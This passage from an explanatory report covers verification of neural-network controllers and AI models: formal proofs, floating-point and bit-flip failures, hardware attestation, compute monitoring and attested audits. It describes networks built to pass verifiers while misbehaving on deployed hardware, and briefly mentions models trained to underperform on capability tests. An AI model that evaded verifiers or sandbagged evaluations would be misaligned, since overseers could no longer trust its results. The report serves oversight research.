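Bak and Tran also did not compare the networks with the original lookup table in these encounters, so the study does not show how much the networks contributed to the failures. If the table contains the same advisories, the networks approximated it correctly and the problem is in the table or the system's range. In that case, training the networks to match the table more closely would not prevent the failures.

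### How large a system can verifiers handle?

An annual competition tracks the progress of closed-loop verifiers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how five of them performed on 12 benchmark problems. One of them, CORA, proved that a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) would settle at its target height within five seconds. The proof took about 30 seconds for a model with 12 state variables, which describe the drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation.

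*Closing the Loop* tests CLIPPER on nine of the competition's systems, but models their motion in discrete steps. Some of the systems have more than one controller, so there are 12 problems, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. The specification is true in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. None of those six has more than six state variables, and the largest network has three hidden layers of 100 units, or about 21,000 weights.

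| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | Horizon | CORA, continuous time | CLIPPER, discrete time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 4 s |
| Simple steered vehicle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | Proved in 8 s | Proved in 79 s |
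| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 423 s | Proved in 865 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 30 s | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | Unknown | Unknown |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of state variables. The docking problem has only four, but it has the longest horizon in the table and a wide range of starting positions. CORA's simulations of it looked stable, but the calculated set of states grew too large to be useful. Training also affects difficulty. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the first version of the robot's controller, but only 2 seconds to verify a second version trained to tolerate small errors in its inputs.

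The starting ranges are often small. The quadrotor begins within 0.4 metres of a given point in each direction, with no tilt or rotation. In the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width. That leaves less than 3% (0.4⁴) of the original set of starting states.

The two sets of results also show that the outcome of verification depends on the equations of motion. CORA used continuous equations to prove the specification for two controllers of a cart with a rotating weight, and for one pendulum. *Closing the Loop* reports that the same three specifications fail when the calculation advances in steps of 0.5 seconds for the cart and 0.05 seconds for the pendulum. These results don't contradict each other, because the two analyses describe the motion differently. The continuous equations are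 presumably closer to a real cart, but an engineer would have to measure the cart to find out how close.

Harapanahalli and colleagues took a different approach, training a controller for a quadrotor with 10 state variables at the same time as the certificate that proves a property of it. This took less than 10 minutes. The property is contraction, which roughly means that any two paths of the drone get closer together over time:

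d(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) d(x(0), x′(0))

Here d measures the distance between the paths x and x′, and c is a positive constant. This helps the drone follow a planned route, since it returns to the route after a disturbance. But this applies only while both paths stay within the region the proof covers, and the proof does not guarantee that they will. It also doesn't show that the route is free of obstacles.

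These are impressive results on a hard mathematical problem, and they cover real tasks such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. But the controllers in these benchmarks receive a handful of numbers that describe the plant exactly. A self-driving car uses camera and lidar data, and its networks are far larger. An AI agent's network is larger still, and because there are no equations for the plant, deciding what to prove is difficult, as is finding a proof.

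### A proof with no time limit

Sirman and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a drug-dosing controller that would hold for the whole treatment, however long it lasted. Their example is vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and may fail to cure the infection if it is too low. A neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

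The proof uses a standard model that treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration that it adds at time t is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and V is the volume through which it spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Write P for the height of the peak per unit of dose. The condition on the network is that for every concentration c from zero up to the safe limit L, the dose D(c) that it chooses satisfies

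c + P · D(c) ≤ L

If the limit is 20 units and the patient's blood already contains 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak.

This is a condition on a single run of the network, and a verifier called Marabou can check it. The researchers used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the condition is enough to keep the concentration below the limit forever. They required the time between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. The concentration from all earlier doses is therefore falling when the next dose is given, and the new dose can add no more than the remaining gap. The same argument applies to every later dose.

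The division of labour is clever. Marabou analyses the network, and Rocq handles the drug's movement through the body over time, which Marabou cannot model. But the Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou, or in the software that transfers its result, could invalidate the whole proof.

#### What the proof takes for granted

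The proof assumes that the single-container model is accurate and that the values of kₐ, kₑ and V are right for each patient. Sirman and colleagues say that more accurate models of vancomycin exist, and that they chose this one partly because it is easier to verify. The model also describes a drug that the patient swallows, whereas doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. A hospital therefore could not apply the theorem to its usual vancomycin treatment without changing the model, though the study still demonstrates a method that could suit other drugs.

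The patient's constants can also change during treatment. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the blood, and the drug can damage them. Suppose a patient absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, and the controller sets a first dose so that the drug's concentration should peak exactly at the safe limit. If the elimination rate has fallen to 0.05 per hour, the peak will be about 10% above the limit. The network would still satisfy its specification for the constants used in the proof.

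The theorem also has a problem with patients who already have some of the drug in their blood. It allows for such patients, and the network takes the existing drug into account when choosing the first dose, but the formula for the total concentration adds up only the controller's doses. As written, the theorem therefore does not bound the true concentration for these patients. This looks fairly easy to repair by adding a term for the original drug, which falls over time. The omission still shows why people have to check that the definitions describe the patient, since a proof checker can confirm only that the theorem follows from those definitions.

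A runtime guard could enforce the same limit without any proof about the network by capping each dose at (L − c)/P, although it would depend on the same model and measurements. Neither the guard nor the proof would ensure that the treatment works, because both address only overdoses. A network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would satisfy the specification, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

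## Does the proof still hold on the hardware that runs the controller?

Most verifiers analyse a neural network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The computer that runs the controller rounds its results, adds numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and occasionally suffers a physical fault. Claim 2 in the chain is that the controller's outputs still match those of its mathematical description.

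### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can therefore store 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Consider the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The correct answer is 1, which a computer gets in double precision. In single precision, it has to round the first sum from 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), so subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0.

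The order of the operations also affects the result. Calculating 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead gives 1, even in single precision. A neural network mostly computes long sums, and graphics processors save time by adding different parts of a sum simultaneously. In most layers of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each unit adds 50 products and a constant. There are about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways to add 51 numbers two at a time. Most give almost the same answer, but a verifier that analyses only one of them has not covered the rest.

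### Two kinds of soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees that a sound verifier might give. Here f(x) is the output of the mathematical network, arranged so that the desired property holds when f(x) ≥ 0, and D is the range of inputs. The set r(x, E) contains every output the deployed network could give for input x in an environment E, which includes the precision, rounding rule, hardware, software and order of operations.

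- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it declares the property proved, f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D.
- It is practically sound if, whenever it declares the property proved, z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E) and every x in D that the computer can represent.

They prove that the standard methods for achieving theoretical soundness, including bound propagation, do not guarantee practical soundness. For example, suppose a verifier analyses the sum above in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 and concludes that the result is at least 1. This is true of the mathematical sum, but a single-precision chip that adds in the other order outputs 0. Running the verifier at higher precision would not help, because it would still be analysing a calculation that the chip does not perform.

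Szász and colleagues also show that someone who knows enough about the deployment environment can build a network that behaves harmfully there even though its mathematical model does not. They used such networks, based on one that recognises handwritten digits, to test eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, so they tested ten configurations in total. Alpha-beta-CROWN builds on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN.

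None of the ten configurations was practically sound. All ten missed the harmful behaviour when it depended on numerical precision. In three networks, the behaviour depended on the order of operations. All ten configurations failed on the hardest of these, six failed on the next hardest, and none failed on the easiest. The result for the hardest network is partly theoretical, because its harmful behaviour did not appear in any of the eight deployment environments the researchers tried. The precision failures were real, and changing from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic was enough to cause one.

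Proofs can also fail for networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers on deliberately altered images to make the classifiers robust, then used MIPVerify to check that small changes to an image would not change its label. They ran the networks in five ways on ordinary processors and graphics processors, and each time found images that had passed verification but that the network misclassified after a permitted change. They searched for these images deliberately, choosing cases that had only just passed. This suggests that rounding mainly threatens proofs with almost no margin, unless somebody has tampered with the network.

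### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. For a sum of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, a standard result in numerical analysis is that, in whatever order the computer adds them,

|error| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in single precision. For 1,000 numbers whose sizes total 100, the error is at most about 0.006. If the verifier proves that their sum exceeds a threshold by 0.01, the result is safe in any order. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ the limit is about 4, which covers the actual error of 1.

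A verifier has to widen its range at every sum and carry the extra width through all later layers. This loosens the bounds, so the verifier will return "unknown" more often. The formula covers only plain addition. Winograd convolution, one of the methods Jia and Rinard tested, rearranges the calculation to run faster and produces larger errors, so it would need its own formula.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order because the computer stores every number as a whole number of small steps (of 1/256, for example), and adding whole numbers is exact. Multiplication still requires rounding, but if the computer rounds each product to the nearest step before adding, each error is at most half a step and the order of addition still doesn't matter. Both groups of researchers mention this kind of arithmetic as a way to make sound verification possible.

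Converting a network to fixed-point numbers produces a slightly different network, so engineers have to check its accuracy and repeat any proofs. They also have to show that no value becomes too large for the format. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because a value did not fit into 16 bits. With 16 bits and steps of 1/256, the largest number is just under 128.

Engineers can instead keep floating-point numbers and make the execution deterministic, so that the computer always performs the same operations in the same order. The verifier can then follow that order with the same precision, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that this is practically sound for the sums they analyse, because at each addition the chip's value starts between the two bounds and rounding cannot move it outside them. The verifier's proof then covers the calculation the chip actually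 performs, so it establishes claims 2 and 3 together.

Deterministic execution can slow parallel processors, and the proof applies only to one configuration. A new chip, a different software library or a change in the number of inputs processed at once may alter the order of operations. One network built by Szász and colleagues classified 98.11% of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

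If the order of operations isn't fixed, a verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results to compute exact bounds. Szász and colleagues suspect this is computationally intractable in general, and show that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find those orders. They do not offer a practically sound verifier, and expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment.

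These difficulties are probably manageable for a small controller on a dedicated computer. Engineers could run every possible input to Bak and Tran's quantized version of ACAS Xu on the aircraft's own type of computer. The exact computation of a large AI model is much harder to determine, because the model runs on many processors at once and the number of requests it handles together keeps changing.

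### When a stored number changes

A proof also assumes that the weights stay the same after the computer loads them. A high-energy particle can strike a memory chip and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. The size of the error depends on which bit changes. If a weight is 0.5 in single precision, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

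Bit flips are more common at cruising altitude than on the ground. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, reports that flips could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025. The 600,000 weights of the ACAS Xu networks take up about 2.4 megabytes in single precision, so at that rate unprotected memory holding them would have a flip about every seven hours. Many flips would be harmless, and the peak was short, but a manufacturer with thousands of aircraft in service cannot ignore them.

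### The A320 that pitched down

A flipped bit may have caused injuries on a passenger aircraft less than two weeks before that storm. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

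On 28 November, regulators ordered airlines to return the affected computer to an earlier software version, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates the European regulator's original emergency order, identifies the computer as the ELAC B with software version L104. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without being commanded and overload the aircraft's structure.

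Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60% of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the older software, but about 1,000 needed a hardware change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft in the United States might need work, at three hours of labour each.

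The cause of the malfunction is not certain. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cites Airbus's alert to airlines, which gave the root cause as a vulnerability to radiation in that combination of software and hardware. But Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found Airbus's wording puzzling because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day.

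SIDC considers a cosmic ray more plausible than a particle from the Sun, and reports that Airbus reached its diagnosis by ruling out other scenarios in a simulator connected to real aircraft components. That method is reasonable, but it gives weaker evidence than finding the flipped bit would. In July 2026, EASA still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. The NTSB text refers to a concern with the design of the ELAC software and describes the investigation as ongoing.

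If the diagnosis is right, the incident shows that protection against hardware faults can depend heavily on software. Particles strike a computer whichever software version it runs, yet regulators accepted the older version as safe. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, guesses that the developers added a function in L104 and failed to protect the data it used. If so, a proof of the control logic could have been correct for a computer whose memory never changes by itself. To find the fault, engineers would have had to include flipped bits in the proof or introduce them deliberately in tests.

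The ELAC runs conventional software, but the same reasoning applies to a computer that stores a network's weights.

### Protecting memory and calculations

The mailing-list post also points out that certification guidance had long suggested ways to protect data. The simplest is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. If a single bit flips, the count becomes odd and the computer can detect the error, but two flips would go undetected. Hamming codes use several extra bits to locate and correct a single error.

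A computer can also keep three copies of a number and use the value that at least two of them share. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more are wrong is about three in a trillion. Storing the copies takes three times the memory, and the three-in-a-trillion estimate doesn't hold if one event can damage several copies.

Memory protection does not cover every kind of silent data corruption, meaning errors that a computer makes without reporting them. A defective processor might occasionally multiply two numbers incorrectly and store the wrong product with a valid parity bit. To catch this, engineers can run the calculation on two processors and compare the results, which takes roughly twice the computation. Deterministic execution also helps here, because processors that add numbers in different orders can get different results even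 when both work correctly. Engineers then have to allow a tolerance that could hide small faults.

### What correct hardware leaves open

These measures all support claim 2, that the controller computes the function its developers describe. They can't establish claim 1, that the device is running the approved model, because a computer can run the wrong network correctly. They don't establish claim 3 either, but without them a proof of claim 3 provides little evidence about the deployed controller.

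Claims 4 and 5 are about the world outside the computer. In the braking example, rounding the 29-metre stopping distance to single precision changes it by at most about a thousandth of a millimetre, while the wet road adds 25 metres.

Protection against physical faults also adds an assumption to claim 5. A code that corrects one flipped bit works only if two bits in the same stored number rarely flip before the computer corrects the first. How often this happens depends on the memory chip, the altitude and the radiation, so engineers have to measure the flip rate and allow for conditions worse than those they have seen. SIDC notes that the November 2025 storm was only a fraction as intense as one in February 1956.

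## Which AI safety claims can evidence from hardware support?

Attestation, in which a device signs a report of what it has loaded, is the main way to establish claim 1, that the device is running the approved model. Researchers want to use the same kind of evidence to verify how much computation a developer used, which data went into training, and how a model scored on a safety test. All of these claims are about what happened inside a computer, not whether a model is safe.

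### How attestation works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the car in the braking example is running the approved controller. The check relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one weight in the controller changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

The process has five steps, each of which requires some trust:

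1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. The regulator has to trust the manufacturer to keep the private keys secret and to certify only genuine chips.
2. When the computer starts, code fixed permanently in the chip hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the software that runs the controller. Nothing checks the permanent code, so the regulator has to trust whoever wrote it.
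3. The software hashes the controller's weights as it loads them. Someone has to review this software to confirm that it runs the same weights it hashed.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report. The regulator has to assume that nothing altered the software or weights after the computer hashed them.
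5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and controller. The regulator has to trust the verifier and the people who decided which hashes to approve.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe this general architecture in *RFC 9334*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They note that the regulator can first ask the verifier's own computer for an attestation. That helps against a hacked verifier, but somebody then has to check the extra attestation too.

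Chips commonly store the hashes from step 2 in a register that software can change only by the rule

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(program))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program can't erase the record of itself, because the computer hashed it before running it.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields in the attestation results for its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, including the driver version, the firmware version, and whether measurements match the expected values. Fields like these identify the chip's own software, so a chip could pass the check while running any model unless the operator also adds a hash of the model's weights. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not all operators do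 this today.

Sokolov tested the checks with a software emulation of a security chip. The verifier accepted a report with the approved measurements, flagged one with a different hash that simulated a swapped model, and rejected an old report that was resubmitted. It also rejected a valid report attached to a falsified record of an agent's actions. The procedure therefore works as designed, although the test did not use a physical chip or a real model.

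Sokolov acknowledges that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", since people now have to trust the hardware vendor and the verifier. That can still be an improvement, because a car company has an obvious motive to hide that its car ran the wrong software, and the chip's maker usually doesn't.

An operator can hash more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a measurement M that also covers the program running the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. The processor signs

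A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

and the agency awarding the grants publishes the approved hashes in a public log beforehand. This keeps the agency from quietly changing its definition of a correct setup later.

### Claims in order of difficulty

The table runs roughly from the easiest claim to the hardest, assuming that the party making the claim might cheat.

| Claim | Main mechanism | State in 2026 | Cost |
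| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This is a genuine chip of a given type | Report signed with the device key | On sale | Built into the chip |
| The chip is in a given region | Timed replies to trusted landmarks | Feasible now or soon | Probably low |
| The chips did this much computation | Chip counts, power meters, network monitors | Feasible with cooperation, not yet robust against a rival state | Sensors and inspections |
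| The chips were training a model, or only running one | Patterns of network traffic | As above | As above |
| This model ran | Hash of the weights, or recomputation of samples | Attestation on sale for small groups of chips; recomputation still a design | Target for recomputation: below 10% of the hardware's cost |
| This model got this score on this test | Attested test run | Prototype with a small model | 2.2 times an unprotected run on the same kind of processor |
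| This data trained the model | Published hashes and proofs about random steps | Design | Estimated at 2–10% of the training budget, before the cost of the proofs |

### Where the chips are and how much they compute

Manufacturers already sell ways to confirm that a chip is genuine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each chip contains a key fixed during manufacture and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The chips can join a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel offers a service that checks such an environment together with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 chips (Intel, 2026), and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar checks for network cards and switches. However, each environment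 can include at most eight GPUs, and the largest training runs use many thousands.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that chips could verify that they are near trusted landmarks. One way is for a landmark to send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,500 km from the landmark. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

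*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes location verification as a low-cost way for owners to show that they still have export-controlled chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists location among the properties that can be verified today or in the near future. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and the board warns that developers could get around location rules by renting capacity in another country.

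The total amount of computation is harder to establish. It is roughly

C = N × t × F × u

where N chips run for a time t, F is each chip's peak speed, and u is the fraction of that speed they actually achieve. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but u depends on the program. Take 16,384 H100 chips, the number that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a u of 0.4, they perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If inspectors can estimate this only to within 5%, up to 10²⁵ operations could go unexplained. That is about the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk, so a developer could hide a regulated training run within the margin of error.

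Better sensors would narrow the margin. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that engineers could add to existing chips, but these cannot reveal what the chips are calculating. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose rerunning parts of the declared work to see how much computation it needs, then checking that the computation for all the declared work matches the total implied by the power readings. They say this still has unsolved technical problems.

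An accurate total of the computation used would also be only a rough guide to how capable a model is. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that better algorithms may rapidly increase what developers can achieve with the same computation. If so, a fixed computation threshold would let through increasingly capable models.

Distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model) depends on similar sensors. During training, servers exchange corrections to the weights at every step, which generally produces heavier and more regular traffic between them than answering users' questions does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this distinction is verifiable now or will be soon. But reinforcement learning blurs it, because developers have the model produce huge numbers of answers by inference and then train it on the results.

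### Network taps and recomputation

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that verifying neither total computation nor the split between training and inference would be enough to stop a state from secretly developing or deploying AI, and proposes collecting evidence about each run of a model instead.

Devices called network taps would hash the data passing between servers. The country that owns the data centre (the prover) would keep the data, and the rival checking it (the verifier) would receive only the signed hashes. Later, the verifier would choose some records at random, and the prover would have to load them into a sealed computer. The computer would confirm that the records match the hashes, rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs, and compare the outputs. It would output only an answer in an agreed format.

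Random sampling keeps this affordable. If a fraction f of the runs break the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one in every 1,000 runs is a violation, checking 5,000 runs would catch at least one violation 99.3% of the time. A government that needs its cheating to stay secret has to avoid detection every time, so even light sampling could deter it.

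This formula assumes that any violation that is checked will be detected. Cankaya considers the hardest case to be an approved model running for a forbidden purpose. Rerunning the model would reproduce its output perfectly, so the sealed computer would have to infer the purpose from the text, which is much less certain.

A verifier can also raise false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, but also from a software bug, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or numerical differences between chips. If one honest run in a million fails to match and the verifier checks a million runs a day, it will get about one false alarm a day. A cheating state could then dismiss a real detection as another malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

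Cankaya aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally below 1%, and to install it within weeks or months using existing parts. No one has measured these figures on a working system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For inference, a developer first publishes a hash c of its weights. When the model later turns an input x into an output y, the developer produces a proof that it knows weights w for which

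H(w) = c and f_w(x) = y

where f_w is the model with those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing w, and without trusting the chip that did the calculation.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, review how long zero-knowledge proofs have taken so far. One system took about an hour to prove a single result from a model with 81 million weights. A faster one took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. A single pass through a model of that size normally takes a fraction of a second. These systems also convert the model to exact arithmetic, so their proofs cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

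Training is harder, because a large run involves millions of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They propose to avoid most of this by proving only a few randomly chosen steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
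2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. The taps provide a record that the developer does not control.
3. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves that the declared procedure, data and weights lead to the published hashes.

The dataset's hash is the top of a Merkle tree, which a computer builds by hashing each item, then hashing pairs of hashes until only one is left. To prove that a particular item belongs to a dataset of about a billion items, the developer needs to supply only 30 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and can keep the other items secret.

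Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips perform calculations in a fixed order. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

The proposal would be a major improvement if it worked, but its estimate does not include generating the proofs, and it lists 13 open problems. The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every input. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Both are common in leading systems.

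Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer trained on the data it had committed to. If the dataset contained instructions for making a weapon, the proof would still be valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest adding proofs that the data passed a content filter, which would help to the extent that the filter catches dangerous material.

### An attested score of 99%

Suppose a company publishes an attested report that its model M scored 99% on safety test T. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that can produce reports like this. The developer encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement, which in simplified form is

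Sign(H(M), H(T), 99%)

Neither side sees the other's files. When a customer later uses the model, another protected environment checks that the model's weights have the same hash before running it.

Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Each 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) cost $5.80 on a protected processor, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection, and $0.12 on a GPU. Protection therefore multiplied the cost by 2.2, and the protected runs cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also report a figure of 21.7 times, which compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. They expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

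If the hardware and software are trustworthy, the report shows that the company didn't test a different model, change the questions or make up the score. It also guards against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car company could use such records after a crash to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. But nothing in the Uber or Cruise investigations suggests that either car was running the wrong model, so an attestation would probably have confirmed what everyone already believed.

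The report doesn't show that the test T measures safety. If T were a list of arithmetic problems, the report would have the same form and its signature would be just as valid. The auditor also has a good reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. The public therefore sees only a hash of the test and has to rely on the judgement of somebody who has read it.

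The report also does not show that M will behave the same way elsewhere. In use, the model may receive different instructions, have access to tools, or deal with people trying to mislead it. The prototype had a version of this problem because memory limits forced the researchers to test a compressed copy of the model, with each weight rounded to four bits. Their protocol can prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the original 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

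The company might also have picked its best result. Suppose T has 1,000 questions, and each answer independently has a 1.5% chance of being unsafe. The model's average score is then 98.5%, but it has about a 12% chance of scoring 99% or more on a single run. If the company runs the test 20 times, the chance that at least one run reaches 99% is over 90%. All 20 attested reports would be true. An auditor could deal with this by requiring the company to register each run publicly before it starts.

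### Chips that enforce rules

To build verification into hardware, Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that could inspect all the data entering and leaving the chip. The processor could sign reports about the chip's work and combine them with reports from thousands of other chips. A developer could then prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing exactly how much computation it used. Petrie and colleagues call these mechanisms "flexible" hardware-enabled guarantees because the parties in charge could update the rules.

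The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing to run large workloads without a valid licence or stopping a training run if the model scores too highly on a test of dangerous capabilities. This would make it a kind of runtime guard, which can only be as good as its specification. The processor can enforce "stop after 10²⁵ operations" because it can count operations, but to enforce "do not train a dangerous model", somebody has to choose a test score to stand in for danger. Petrie and colleagues say that making such tests robust is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained the model to underperform on them.

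Enforcement also gives a lot of power to whoever sets the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that verification systems could centralise information and power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Estimates of how long such hardware would take to develop vary widely. IFP, an American think tank, published an essay proposing a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to develop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

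The estimates differ partly because the IFP programme would end with a prototype for industry to develop, while the longer estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole computer clusters. The estimates also come from people with a stake in the answer, since the IFP essay is by one of the people behind flexible guarantees and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues favour a rival method. Petrie and colleagues themselves say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

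### Does AI control the weapon at all?

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) considers how inspectors could confirm that AI has no control over certain functions of a weapon, such as the decision to fire. This claim is attractive to verify because, if true, it holds however the AI behaves.

Inspecting all of a military drone's software would mean reading secret and often unintelligible code, which few governments would allow. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests dividing the drone into two kinds of zone. The "quarantine zones" hold the operating system and other secret software. Inspectors would not open them and would assume that they contain AI. The "verification zones" hold the parts that release the weapon. Inspectors would have access to these zones and would trace where the commands to those parts come from. The drone would fail if a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, and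 pass if such commands could come only from a human operator's controls.

Inspectors could also look for AI chips and see which parts of the drone the chips connect to. Hashing the approved code would let inspectors check later whether anyone had changed it.

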